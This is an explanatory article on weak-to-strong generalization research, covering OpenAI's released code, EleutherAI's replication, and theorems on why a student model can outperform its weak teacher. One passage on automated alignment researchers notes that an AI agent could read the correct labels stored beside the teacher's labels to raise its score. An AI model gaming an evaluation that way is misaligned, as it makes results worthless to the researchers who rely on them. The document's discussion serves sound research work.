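OpenAI published the code on GitHub under the MIT license, which lets people copy, change and sell it. The code is a rewrite of the language experiment, limited to tasks with two possible answers. In the accompanying notes, Burns and colleagues warned that it was "not well tested" and did not use the paper's exact settings. They said it gave broadly similar results if users chose models of very different sizes and repeated each run with different random seeds, but most outsiders could not afford such large gaps in size.

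### What the repository contains

The code supports eight public language models, four sizes of GPT-2 and four Qwen models from Alibaba with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. On a machine with a single GPU, it runs only the GPT-2 models and the smallest Qwen, and stops with an error for larger ones. Even with a memory-saving training method, the largest Qwen uses about 60 gigabytes on each of eight GPUs.

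The released code comes with five datasets: Amazon product reviews, science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), reading questions that need common sense (CosmosQA), and Anthropic's public data on which chatbot responses people preferred. The Anthropic data is the closest substitute for OpenAI's private ChatGPT comparisons, but the model sees one conversation and learns to predict whether it was the preferred version, instead of comparing two responses. Often there is no good answer, so a poor score on this dataset is weak evidence about reward modeling.

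Users can train the student with plain imitation, the auxiliary confidence loss, or a product loss. The product loss multiplies the teacher's probability for each answer by the student's and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2, the target for "yes" is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or about 0.37. In early experiments by Burns and colleagues, the product loss beat plain imitation on two language tasks but did much worse than their main confidence loss. They thought it might still be useful for tasks where the model writes text, because it does not depend on the other examples in a batch.

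The code differs from the paper in several ways:

| | Paper | Public code |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4 family | GPT-2 and Qwen |
| Language datasets | 22 | 4, of which 3 are among the paper's 22 |
| Chess puzzles | Yes | No |
| Human preference data | ChatGPT comparisons (private) | Anthropic's public data |
| End of training on language tasks | Early, judged by agreement with held-out weak labels | After two full passes through the data |
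| Weight on the student's own predictions | Rises steadily to 0.5 or 0.75 over the first 20% of training | Rises to 0.05 over the first 10%, then jumps to 0.5 |
| Share of predictions rounded to "yes" | Half of each batch | The average "yes" probability in the teacher's labels |

The jump in the weight looks like a mistake, since dividing by the length of the warm-up would have made it rise steadily. So anyone who saw no benefit from this code's confidence loss had not quite tested the paper's method. The lack of early stopping also matters a little. On OpenAI's language tasks, stopping early based on the weak labels raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points over training to the end.

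### The image experiment

A separate folder contains code to repeat the paper's side experiment on image recognition, the only part that outsiders could rerun with the same models. AlexNet labels 40,000 photographs to train the students, and another 10,000 are used for testing. The students are built on larger networks, called DINO models, which learned from images without labels and so had not been trained on the categories.

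Using this code, Burns and colleagues trained students that scored 61.9% and 66.6%, against ceilings of 64.5% and 74.0%. The weak supervisor, AlexNet, scored 56.6%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was therefore 67% and 57%, whereas the paper reports 58% and 42% for the same pairs of models. The README warns of random variation, which affects PGR more when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow. In the first pair, that gap is only 7.9 points, so one extra point of student accuracy adds almost 13 points of PGR.

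### One run from start to finish

A beginner's guide on the forum LessWrong, *Getting started with AI alignment research*, walks through a complete run of the code with two sizes of GPT-2. Its author rented a machine with one RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, and recommended at least 60 gigabytes of disk space. The code failed with newer versions of the software libraries until the author added a setting to one line. After that, one command, `python sweep.py --model_sizes=gpt2,gpt2-medium`, downloaded the models and data and completed the run.

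1. By default the code uses SciQ. It pairs each science question with either its correct answer or a wrong one, chosen at random, and the model has to predict whether the answer is correct. It then splits the training questions in half.
2. It fine-tunes the small GPT-2 on the first half with correct labels. This is the teacher, and it scored 65.0% on the test questions. The teacher then labels the second half with probabilities.
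3. It fine-tunes GPT-2 medium on the first half with correct labels. This model scored 69.9%, which is the strong ceiling.
4. It fine-tunes a fresh copy of GPT-2 medium on the second half, using only the teacher's labels. This student scored 65.5%.

The PGR is (65.5 − 65.0) / (69.9 − 65.0), or about 0.10.

That half-point gain is too small to count as weak-to-strong generalization. The same command also trains each model on labels from an earlier copy of itself, so there is no stronger student. In that comparison, the small model went from 65.0% to 65.2% and the medium one fell from 69.9% to 68.9%, so a half-point change can occur without a stronger student. The run shows that the software works. The next step would be to widen the gap between the weak and strong models and repeat the run with other random seeds.

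The command saves computing power by using each model trained on correct labels as both a ceiling and a teacher. A full sweep over seven models, the largest set in OpenAI's example notebook for plotting results, takes 35 training runs. OpenAI's original script would have needed 84, because it trained a new teacher and a new ceiling for every pair. The drawback is that the ceiling and the student now learn from different halves of the data. The notebook calculates the PGR for each pair and reports the median, leaving out pairs where the larger model's ceiling is no higher than the teacher's score.

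### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that works on open models, ran a much fuller test in 2024. Its teacher was Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and its student was Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion. The team used 25 datasets: the paper's 22, a second version of SciQ that includes supporting evidence, and two others.

The student beat its teacher on 21 of the 25 datasets. On the other four, the teacher, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect, which left no gap to recover. These were three of the ethics datasets and OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. A model with 0.5 billion parameters is unlikely to know enough to score that well, so the formatting of the questions may have given the answers away.

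EleutherAI measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so its PGRs are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Like OpenAI, it decided when to stop training by checking the student against held-out weak labels, which does not require correct answers. It used the confidence loss by default, so it compared that loss with plain imitation separately.

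The confidence loss did better than plain imitation on 16 of the 21 datasets. If it made no difference, it would do better on 16 or more only about 1% of the time. But EleutherAI's tests, which also account for the size of each improvement or decline, gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The confidence loss probably helped by small amounts on most datasets and hurt by larger amounts on a few.

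Nothing else that the team tried beat ordinary weak-to-strong training consistently:

- An entropy loss, which uses the student's own probabilities without rounding them to a firm yes or no.
- A confidence-window loss, which trains the student only on examples it is unsure about.
- Strong-to-strong training, in which the student relabels its own training data and a fresh copy learns from the new labels. The team did this twice in a row.
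- Probes, which are simple classifiers that the team trained on the student's internal activations and the teacher's labels. The team used them in three ways: to answer the test questions directly, to relabel the training data, and to find and drop the 10% or so of examples where they disagreed most with the teacher. The probes sometimes beat the student, but on many datasets they did badly.

EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. A few failed methods are weak evidence for that. Comparing the student with the strong ceiling is a more direct check, because a student that scores below it probably has something left to learn or to show. EleutherAI also said that its negative results might not hold for larger models.

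### What open models could not check

The largest gain in OpenAI's paper came from using the confidence loss when the smallest teacher supervised GPT-4. To place its models on OpenAI's chart, EleutherAI had to guess GPT-4's size, which OpenAI has not published. EleutherAI assumed that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of the parameter count. On those assumptions, Llama 3 8B used about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's compute, and the gap between teacher and student was about 250-fold, compared with about ten-million-fold for OpenAI's widest gap. In the range EleutherAI could test, OpenAI had also found little benefit from the confidence loss, so the two results are consistent, but EleutherAI's result does not confirm the large gain.

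The estimate is rough because it assumes that developers train larger models on proportionally more text. By 2024 they were training small models on far more text than that rule implies, so Llama 3 8B was probably closer to GPT-4 than estimated.

OpenAI's code did allow wider gaps. By the same rule, the gap between the smallest GPT-2 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen would be about 300,000-fold, but using that pair takes a machine with eight large GPUs. With one GPU, the widest gap is about 200-fold.

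Outsiders could not compare results dataset by dataset either, because OpenAI replaced the dataset names in its detailed charts with randomly ordered numbers for confidentiality. Someone who measured a PGR on BoolQ could not tell which of the 22 curves to compare it with.

Outsiders also could not reproduce the poor result on reward modeling, because the ChatGPT comparisons were private. They could test public preference data, but a better score there might only mean that the public data was easier. This is a serious limitation because reward modeling closely resembles the real problem.

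Open models provided a better test in one respect. All of OpenAI's models shared an architecture and a pretraining dataset, so the effect might have depended on the teacher and student having learned from the same text. The models EleutherAI used came from two different companies, and the effect still appeared on every dataset with a gap to recover. However, it may be harder for a student to copy the errors of an unrelated model, and Burns and colleagues had found that errors that are hard to copy lead to better generalization. Pairs from different companies may therefore somewhat overstate the effect.

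### Maintenance and later code

When they released the code, Burns and colleagues said they might change it significantly within a week, and they later replaced the main script with the simpler one in the example above. Outsiders also tried to improve the code. By January 2025, 20 people had proposed 25 changes and OpenAI had accepted 8 of them, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai / weak-to-strong issue stats*.

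Activity then nearly stopped. SourcePulse's *weak-to-strong*, an undated summary of the project, listed 2,529 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users), only seven of them from the previous 90 days. Stars show that people noticed the project but don't measure how many ran the code. Nobody had changed the code for about a year, and nobody had reported a problem or proposed a change in the previous month.

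EleutherAI had already written its own code, based partly on OpenAI's, for practical reasons. OpenAI's program is designed for models organized like GPT-2 or the first Qwen models. EleutherAI's two models are organized differently and would not have loaded without changes. EleutherAI's version also has many more datasets and lets users switch between losses and probes with a command-line option. By default it uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. This greatly reduces the computing resources needed to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter student.

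In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues released code with *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* for use by AI agents that propose and run the experiments themselves. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of the team, had also helped write OpenAI's code. The models were again small and public. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes a Qwen teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a Qwen student with 4 billion.

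Agents need a stricter setup than people do. OpenAI's code saves the correct answer to each question in the same file as the teacher's label, which is convenient for a researcher measuring the teacher's errors, but an agent trying to raise its score could read the answers. SourcePulse's newer *automated-w2s-research* warns that an agent may still be able to reach the correct labels when the code runs on a single local machine, which would make the results worthless.

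## Why can a student outperform the teacher whose labels it learns from?

A student that learned its teacher's labels perfectly would repeat all of the teacher's mistakes, so it can only do better on questions where it disagrees with the labels. On yes-or-no questions, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree, so the student must be right in more than half of the disagreements to outperform the teacher. Suppose the teacher gets 80 of 100 questions right and the student disagrees with it on 15. If the student is right on 10 of those 15, it scores 85. If it is right on only 5, it scores 75.

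A student trained only to imitate its teacher is rewarded only for agreeing with it, so it is not obvious why the student should ever do better. Lang and colleagues give an example where it does not. Their teacher is the film-review rule, which labels a review by whichever of the words "incredible" and "horrible" appears more often and skips the review if neither does. Suppose the student sees only which words a review contains. It can match every label by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and no weight on anything else. That is the best possible result in training, but the student can only guess on reviews that contain neither word.

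In their experiments, the student instead worked from the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. This student cannot easily pick out two words and ignore the rest, so it cannot match the rule exactly. The explanation for weak-to-strong generalization therefore has to involve what is hard for a student to fit. In May 2024, two groups proved theorems based on this idea, in quite different ways.

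### Mistakes with correct neighbors

An OpenAI grant partly supported the project of Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan. They start from the idea that each example has neighbors, which for a film review could be its paraphrases. Their theory needs two assumptions.

The first is robustness, meaning that the student gives an example and its neighbors the same answer. The second is expansion, meaning, roughly, that the examples the teacher got wrong have many neighbors that it got right. More precisely, the truly negative reviews that the teacher has labeled fall into two groups, those labeled correctly and those labeled wrongly. If a set of correctly labeled reviews that the student also gets right makes up a share s of the first group, its neighbors must make up more than a share c × s of the second. The number c measures the expansion, and a value near 1 means that almost every mistake has a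 correctly labeled neighbor. The condition only has to hold for sets that are larger than some minimum share, q, and that a student of the chosen type could produce.

For example, a reviewer might call a film "an incredible waste of time". The rule wrongly labels this review positive, but it correctly labels the paraphrase "a horrible waste of time" negative. A robust student must answer both the same way, so it can match the wrong label only by contradicting the correct one. If the teacher is right more often than not, a student trying to match as many labels as possible will usually do better by contradicting the wrong one. Lang and colleagues call this effect pseudolabel correction.

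Their theorem puts a limit on the student's error within each true class. If the teacher mislabels a share α of the examples, then

student's true error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α × (1 − 3c/2) + 2α/(1 − 2α) × share of examples where the student is not robust

For example, suppose the teacher mislabels 20% of examples, c is 0.9, and the student is robust everywhere and disagrees with 20% of the labels. The limit is 0.20 + 0.20 × (1 − 1.35) = 0.13, so the student is wrong at most 13% of the time. Without expansion and robustness, the best available limit would be 40%, because every disagreement might be a new mistake on top of the teacher's. If the student were not robust on 10% of examples, the last term would add 6.7 percentage points and almost eliminate the guaranteed improvement.

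The theorem also requires the student to fit the labels reasonably well. In this case, the student can disagree with the label or be non-robust on at most 33.5% of examples.

### Examples the teacher cannot label

Lang and colleagues also explain coverage expansion, in which a student can judge the reviews that the rule skips. They assume that these reviews have both correctly and wrongly labeled neighbors, in roughly the right proportions.

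The argument is easiest to follow when c is 1 and the student is fully robust. Suppose the student is wrong on a share m of the unlabeled reviews in one class. The neighbors of those reviews include at least a share m of the correctly labeled ones. The student must be wrong there too, so it disagrees with their labels. The neighbors of the other unlabeled reviews include at least a share 1 − m of the wrongly labeled ones. There the student is right, so again it disagrees with the labels. Its total disagreement is therefore at least

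m × (1 − α) + (1 − m) × α = α + m × (1 − 2α)

Rearranging gives m ≤ (disagreement − α) / (1 − 2α). If the teacher mislabels 20% of the reviews it covers and the student disagrees with 26% of the labels, the student is wrong on at most 0.06/0.6, or 10%, of the reviews it never saw a label for. A smaller c gives a looser limit.

Earlier theories of this kind mostly required the student to give an example the same answer as every one of its neighbors, however unusual. Real language models rarely meet that standard. Lang and colleagues relaxed it so that the student only has to give most examples the same answer as most of their neighbors. For instance, if a random review and a random paraphrase of it get different answers 1% of the time, then at most 10% of reviews can have more than a tenth of their paraphrases answered differently. This weaker requirement needs a stronger expansion assumption,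 which must hold even when a small fraction of the connections between neighbors is ignored.

### Testing the assumptions on film reviews

Lang and colleagues also tried to check whether expansion holds on real data, which earlier work had seldom done. They generated neighbors with a paraphrasing model, and blocked it from writing "incredible" or "horrible" when they needed a neighbor the rule would not label. Testing every possible set would take far too long, so they trained students on different samples of the data, measured the expansion of the set each student produced, and kept the smallest value.

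| True class | Measured c | Teacher's error | Limit on student's error | Student's error | Limit on unlabeled reviews | Student's error on unlabeled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% | 37% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% | 33% | 29% |

The first five columns cover reviews that the rule labels, and the student's errors are the worst from five training runs. On negative reviews, the student corrected its teacher, as the theory predicted. On positive reviews, the measured expansion was lower, the theory did not guarantee improvement, and the student did slightly worse than the rule. On unlabeled reviews, the student did much better than guessing in both classes. The limits for unlabeled reviews come from a version of the theorem with separate expansion values for correctly and wrongly labeled neighbors.

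This is encouraging because the theory distinguished a case where the effect occurred from one where it did not. But the test used only one dataset and one very crude teacher, and the search for the worst set was not exhaustive. If it missed a set with less expansion, the true limits are higher than those in the table.

The theory also implies that a student will struggle to correct some kinds of teacher mistakes. If a teacher mislabels every sarcastic review, and paraphrases of sarcastic reviews are also sarcastic, the mislabeled reviews have no correctly labeled neighbors. Robustness then doesn't lead the student to correct them.

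### A student that cannot fit its teacher's errors

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explained the effect without relying on neighbors. They studied tasks where the answer is a number, such as a molecule's solubility, and measured error as the average squared difference from the correct answer. In their setup, pretraining produces features, the numbers a model uses to represent an input. Fine-tuning leaves the features fixed and only fits a simple function on top of them, typically the network's last layer. The strong student has better features than its teacher.

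Their result relates three quantities. The teacher's error and the student's error are both measured against the correct answers. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's answers and the teacher's labels. They proved that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit, which is how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels. For example, if the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The result is attractive for superalignment because researchers can measure the misfit without knowing any correct answers.

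The theorem assumes nothing about the teacher and makes two main assumptions about the student. The first is that the set of functions the student can learn is convex, meaning that if the student can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them. This is true of linear functions, and therefore of a last layer that outputs a plain number. The second is that some last layer on top of the student's features would give the correct answer every time.

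### Why the inequality holds

The proof treats functions as points in space, where the squared distance between two functions is their average squared difference. Let T be the teacher, G the correct function and S the trained student. The student trains until it matches the teacher's labels as closely as it can, so S is the point nearest to T in the set of functions the student can learn. This point is called the projection of T onto that set.

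1. G is in the set because the correct function is within reach. Since the set is convex, every point on the straight line from S to G is in it too.
2. Move a small fraction t of the way from S toward G. The squared distance to T changes from the misfit to

   misfit + 2t × average[(G − S)(S − T)] + t² × (student's error)

3. S was already the nearest point, so this cannot be smaller than the misfit. Subtracting the misfit and dividing by t leaves 2 × average[(G − S)(S − T)] + t × (student's error) ≥ 0. As t shrinks to zero, the last term vanishes, so average[(G − S)(S − T)] cannot be negative.
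4. The teacher's error is the squared distance from T to G. Going by way of S, it equals

   student's error + misfit + 2 × average[(G − S)(S − T)]

   The last term is zero or positive, so the teacher's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit.

T, S and G form a triangle whose angle at S is at least 90 degrees, and the inequality is the Pythagorean theorem adapted to such triangles. When the student's functions are linear, the set contains the whole line through S and G. The student could then move away from G as well as toward it, so the leftover term must be zero and the gain exactly equals the misfit.

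Suppose the correct answer is always twice the input, and the student can only multiply the input by a fixed number. The teacher answers 3 for an input of 1, which is off by 1, and −2 for an input of −1, which is correct. No single multiplier gives both answers. The closest is 2.5, so the student answers 2.5 and −2.5. The student's squared error is 0.25 on each input, while the teacher's averages 0.5. The improvement of 0.25 equals the misfit, which is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's. The student does worse than the teacher on the second input but better overall, because it cannot reproduce the inconsistency in the teacher's answers.

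This is consistent with the theory by Lang and colleagues, in which a student that disagrees less with its labels gets a better guarantee. In both theories, the student fits the labels as closely as its limits allow, and the gain comes from the disagreement that remains. If the teacher is wrong 20% of the time and c is 0.9, a fully robust student must disagree with at least about 18% of the labels. Disagreement beyond what its limits impose mostly means the student is adding its own mistakes.

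### What happens when the assumptions fail

The guarantee fails if the student cannot represent the correct function. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 5, the teacher's label is 4, and the student can output any number up to 2. The student outputs 2, the closest it can get to the label. Its squared error is 9, much worse than the teacher's 1, despite a large misfit of 4.

Whether the student's possible outputs form a convex set also matters. Suppose the correct answer is 0, the teacher's label is 6, and the student can output only 0 or 10. It outputs 10, which is nearer to 6, so its squared error is 100 compared with the teacher's 36. If it could also output the numbers in between, it would output 6 and have the same error as the teacher.

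Charikar and colleagues proved a second theorem for students that can only approximate the correct function and that see a limited number of labels. The same inequality holds, with additional error terms. One grows with the square root of ε, the student's error when it trains on correct answers. An ε of 0.01 therefore adds some multiple of 0.1, which could cancel the whole gain in the example with a teacher error of 0.30. The other terms are inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

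### What the experiments on numerical tasks found

Charikar and colleagues first tested the inequality on artificial data, with a two-layer network as the teacher and an eight-layer network as the student. Across 100 tasks, the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. It also did so in three cases the theorem does not cover, where they passed the student's output through a nonlinear function to make its set of functions non-convex.

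They then ran experiments on real data. In one, a language model pretrained on molecules learned to predict properties such as solubility, with eight much smaller versions of itself as teachers. In others, models scored essays by English learners and rated French reviews of public services. The gain again rose with the misfit.

The molecule results also show how far real data can be from the theorem's assumptions. The researchers suggested picking the teacher with the smallest difference between its error and the misfit, since the theorem gives that difference as the limit on the student's error. On two of the three datasets, this picked the teacher with the best student. On the third, FreeSolv, it picked a teacher whose student had an error of about 5.0, while the best student's error was 3.8.

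But the limits themselves were wrong. On Lipop, the dataset where the method worked most cleanly, the chosen student had an average error of 1.07, above its limit of 0.90. On ESOL, the limit was negative for four of the eight teachers, although a squared error can't be negative. Charikar and colleagues attributed this to the additional error terms. The misfit therefore helped identify the better student but didn't guarantee how good any student was. The method also requires the teacher's error, and calculating that requires some correct answers.

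### From numbers to categories

Most weak-to-strong experiments, including OpenAI's, use questions with a fixed set of answers and train models with cross-entropy rather than squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to this case.

They noticed that the geometric argument works for any Bregman divergence, a family of ways to measure how different two things are. To build one, take a bowl-shaped function, draw the tangent at a point y, and measure how far the function at another point x lies above that tangent. If the function is x², the result is the squared difference. With a function based on entropy, the result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which compares two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no question on which one model gives "yes" a probability of p and the other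 gives it q,

KL(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Unlike distance, KL depends on the order. Ordinary training on a teacher's labels minimizes KL(teacher, student), known as forward KL. The proof requires the student to come first, KL(student, teacher), known as reverse KL. If the student trains that way, and the two assumptions hold, then

student's cross-entropy ≤ teacher's cross-entropy − KL(student, teacher)

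Reverse KL penalizes the student less than forward KL does for being confident where its teacher is unsure, and more for being unsure where its teacher is confident. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.99, forward KL is about 1.18 and reverse KL about 0.46. If the two probabilities are swapped, the KL values swap too.

The usual classifier does not meet the convexity assumption. It passes its output through a function that squeezes any number into a probability, and the average of two such classifiers is generally not another one. Mulgund and Pabbaraju solve this by training a weighted average of k classifiers on top of the student's features. The inequality then holds up to an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so using four times as many classifiers halves the error. The error grows with the number of possible answers.

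They tested this with the smallest GPT-2 as the teacher, three larger GPT-2 models as students, and four of the five datasets in OpenAI's code. They left out Anthropic's preference data because no model in OpenAI's results seemed to do better than guessing on it. With k set to 100, every student had lower cross-entropy than its teacher, and larger students had a larger misfit and lower cross-entropy. They found the same pattern when AlexNet supervised larger image models.

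However, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, which the theorem does not allow when the student can represent the target. Mulgund and Pabbaraju suspected that the student could not, because even students trained on correct labels made substantial errors. When they used the predictions of the best such student as the correct answers instead, the gain and the misfit matched much better. This supports their explanation, but it also means that the guarantee fits the real target less well than one chosen so that the student can represent it.

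The guarantee covers cross-entropy but not accuracy. Suppose a teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 0.51 on all ten questions in a test, while the student gives it 0.99 on nine and 0.49 on one. The student has a lower average cross-entropy than the teacher (0.08 versus 0.67) but also a lower accuracy (90% versus 100%). On three of the four datasets in the GPT-2 experiments, accuracy never fell as the student model got larger.

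### Reverse KL in practice

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) independently arrived at the same inequality for reverse KL in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. They kept the convexity assumption that Mulgund and Pabbaraju relaxed, and proved a version for students that cannot quite reach the correct function and that learn from a limited number of labels. They say the assumption covers a student that trains only its last layer. That claim is too broad for classifiers, for the reason Mulgund and Pabbaraju give, so neither theorem strictly covers an ordinary classifier trained with reverse KL.

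Their experiments are more relevant to alignment because they used reward modeling, the task on which plain imitation had done worst in OpenAI's tests. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to predict which of two responses was better, using one dataset about harmlessness and one about helpfulness. Each teacher learned from 4,000 correctly labeled examples, then labeled another 4,000 for the student. With GPT-2 models, reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 combinations of teacher, student and dataset. With the reverse losses, the student matched or beat its teacher in 10 of the 12.

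The consistent results are good evidence that reverse KL helps in this setting, although the 12 combinations are not independent tests because they all draw on the same four related models. The two exceptions show that the guarantee does not always hold in practice. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small and that reverse KL could amplify the errors of a confidently wrong teacher. In the example above, a student that doubts a teacher's 0.99 has a higher loss under reverse KL whether or not the teacher is right.

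### Disagreement limits the gain

In *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how much a student can gain, using another broad family of measures, the f-divergences. An f-divergence takes the ratio of two probabilities for each possible answer, applies a convex function f to it, and averages the results. The family includes KL in both directions, the Hellinger distance (based on the square roots of the probabilities) and several others.

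They proved that the student's error can differ from the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. This generalizes the accounting at the start of this section. A student with unlimited data that fits the labels perfectly ends up as good as its teacher, which is one reason to stop training early. The result requires neither convexity nor a target the student can represent, but it is weaker because it allows the student to be either better or worse than its teacher by up to that amount.

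In their experiments, losses that include reverse KL consistently beat cross-entropy. When the researchers corrupted between 10% and 40% of the teacher's labels, the Hellinger distance performed best. At 50%, two other f-divergences still beat cross-entropy. The researchers also proved that, once OpenAI's confidence term is added, training with one f-divergence is equivalent to training with another and a suitably altered confidence term. In principle, a developer could get the benefit of a different loss by changing the confidence term, though the right change may be hard to find.

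### When a large misfit is a bad sign

A developer who uses the inequality by Charikar and colleagues to treat misfit as a measure of progress could be misled. When the researchers swapped the roles so that the eight-layer network taught the two-layer one, the teacher's labels were nearly correct, but the student could not reproduce them, and the misfit matched the amount by which the student was worse than its teacher. They got the same reversal without swapping the networks when they gave both much less pretraining data, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one.

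Other work has weakened some of the assumptions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, for example, derives a misfit bound without convexity. But some condition must still connect the student to the correct answers, or the reversed case remains possible.

Superhuman models could also fail in the opposite way, by imitating their teachers too well. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that if the student can learn the teacher's own function, it will copy the teacher exactly and the misfit will be zero. If superhuman models can predict people's errors, as Burns expected, they would be close to that position, and these theorems would guarantee almost no gain.

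Suppose a developer trains a model on human labels and finds a misfit of 0.10. If the model can represent the correct function, its error is at least 0.10 lower than that of the people who supervised it. If it can't, its error may be higher than theirs, even with the same misfit. The strong ceiling would distinguish the two cases, but nobody can measure it on tasks that people cannot judge.

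## Which data and which pretraining make the gain large?

A developer can measure the misfit only after training the student, so this measurement does not help in choosing which examples to label or which model to train. Several groups have looked for properties of the data, or of the student's pretraining, that determine the size of the gain.

### Examples with both an easy and a hard pattern

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala of the University of Wisconsin–Madison trace the gain to training examples that contain both easy patterns, which the teacher and the student can use, and hard patterns, which only the student can use. They call the share of such examples the overlap density.

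In film reviews, the word "horrible" is an easy pattern. A remark such as "I checked my watch four times" is a hard one, because a reader has to work out what it implies. If a review contains both, the teacher labels it negative because of "horrible". The student can learn from that label that checking one's watch is a bad sign, and can then judge a review that mentions only the watch.

Suppose the teacher labels 1,000 reviews, is right 95% of the time when it sees an easy pattern, and otherwise guesses:

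| Patterns in the review | Reviews | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 600 | 570 |
| Hard only | 300 | 150 |
| Both | 100 | 95 |

The teacher scores 81.5%. The 600 easy-only reviews don't contain the hard pattern, and half of the labels on the 300 hard-only reviews are wrong, so the student has to learn the hard pattern from the 100 overlapping reviews. Another 1,000 easy-only reviews would not help it learn that pattern. If the student gets 90% of hard-only reviews right and matches the teacher elsewhere, it will score 93.5% on new reviews with the same mix. Shin and colleagues also proved a version of this argument using expansion theory, with the overlapping examples as the correctly labeled neighbors of the hard-only ones.

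Real examples are not labeled as overlapping, so the researchers estimate which ones are. They first set aside the examples on which the teacher has low confidence, since these probably contain only the hard pattern. They then compare the remaining examples' activations in a network's last layer with those of the hard-only group, and count an example as overlapping if it closely resembles one in that group.

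They tested the idea on 19 datasets with the same teacher and student that EleutherAI had used. For each dataset they built training sets with estimated overlap from 0% to 100%. The student's accuracy generally rose with the overlap. With little overlap the student could do worse than its teacher, and with a lot of overlap it approached the strong ceiling on some datasets. Datasets with few overlapping examples are a problem for the method, because a training set with a high share of those examples has to be small.

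Overlap may not fully explain the improvement, because replacing hard-only examples with overlapping ones also removes the examples that the teacher labels worst, and cleaner labels would help any student. An experiment on artificial data is more convincing on this point because the researchers kept 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only examples and added overlapping ones five at a time. Most of the gain came on hard-only test examples, as the theory predicts.

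Shin and colleagues also proposed a way to choose between sources of unlabeled data. In each round, their algorithm gives every source a score, the estimated overlap density plus a bonus for sources it has rarely tried:

score = estimated overlap density + √(2 ln T / number of times tried)

T is the total number of rounds. With 25 rounds, a source sampled nine times with an estimated density of 0.5 scores 0.5 + 0.85 = 1.35. A source sampled four times with an estimated density of 0.2 scores 0.2 + 1.27 = 1.47, so the algorithm samples it next, in case the low estimate was bad luck. The second term in each sum is a bonus that shrinks each time the algorithm samples that source, so the algorithm increasingly returns to the best source.

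In a test with two sources, one with 90% estimated overlap and one with 10%, the method beat random sampling on product reviews and on questions about dialogues. The researchers say it will not always beat random sampling, because a dataset may have too little overlap or the estimates may be too noisy. The test was also easy, because the two sources differed so much.

### Teachers and students that use different features

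In the overlap theory, the teacher cannot use the hard pattern at all. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, instead consider a teacher and a student that can both do the task but use different features. They measure how complicated a task is for a model by the task's intrinsic dimension for that model, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which fine-tuning has to adjust the model.

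Their example is identifying a car's brand from a photograph. A weak teacher may use the car's overall design, which takes many features, while a strong student may use the logo, which takes few. The teacher learns from a limited number of labeled photographs, so it picks up some accidental associations between designs and brands. These cause mistakes that depend on the design and are almost unrelated to the logo. For a student that uses the logo, the mistakes act like random label noise, which averages out over many examples.

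Dong and colleagues show that, if the features follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the error from this noise shrinks in proportion to d/N, where d is the student's intrinsic dimension and N is the number of weakly labeled examples. A student with an intrinsic dimension of 10 and 1,000 weak labels has a ratio of 0.01. A student with an intrinsic dimension of 100 needs 10,000 labels to reach the same ratio.

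The averaging works only for features the two models don't share. Where they rely on the same features, the student inherits the teacher's errors. Gains should therefore be larger when the models have learned different features, which is another reason to suspect that pairs from different companies overstate the effect. The student's features also have to be sufficient for the task. A student that relies only on logos, for example, will fail on a photograph without one.

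### Learning from labels that are almost random

The teacher can be very bad if enough of its errors average out. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) proved this for a yes-or-no task in which the correct answer depends on a single hidden feature among a huge number of others. Both models can use the hidden feature, but the student's pretraining emphasized it more.

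Both models are linear classifiers that fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, using the smallest weights that do so. Fitting wrong labels usually hurts accuracy on new examples, but a model with far more features than examples can fit them by slightly adjusting many unimportant features, which barely changes its predictions on new examples. Statisticians call this benign overfitting.

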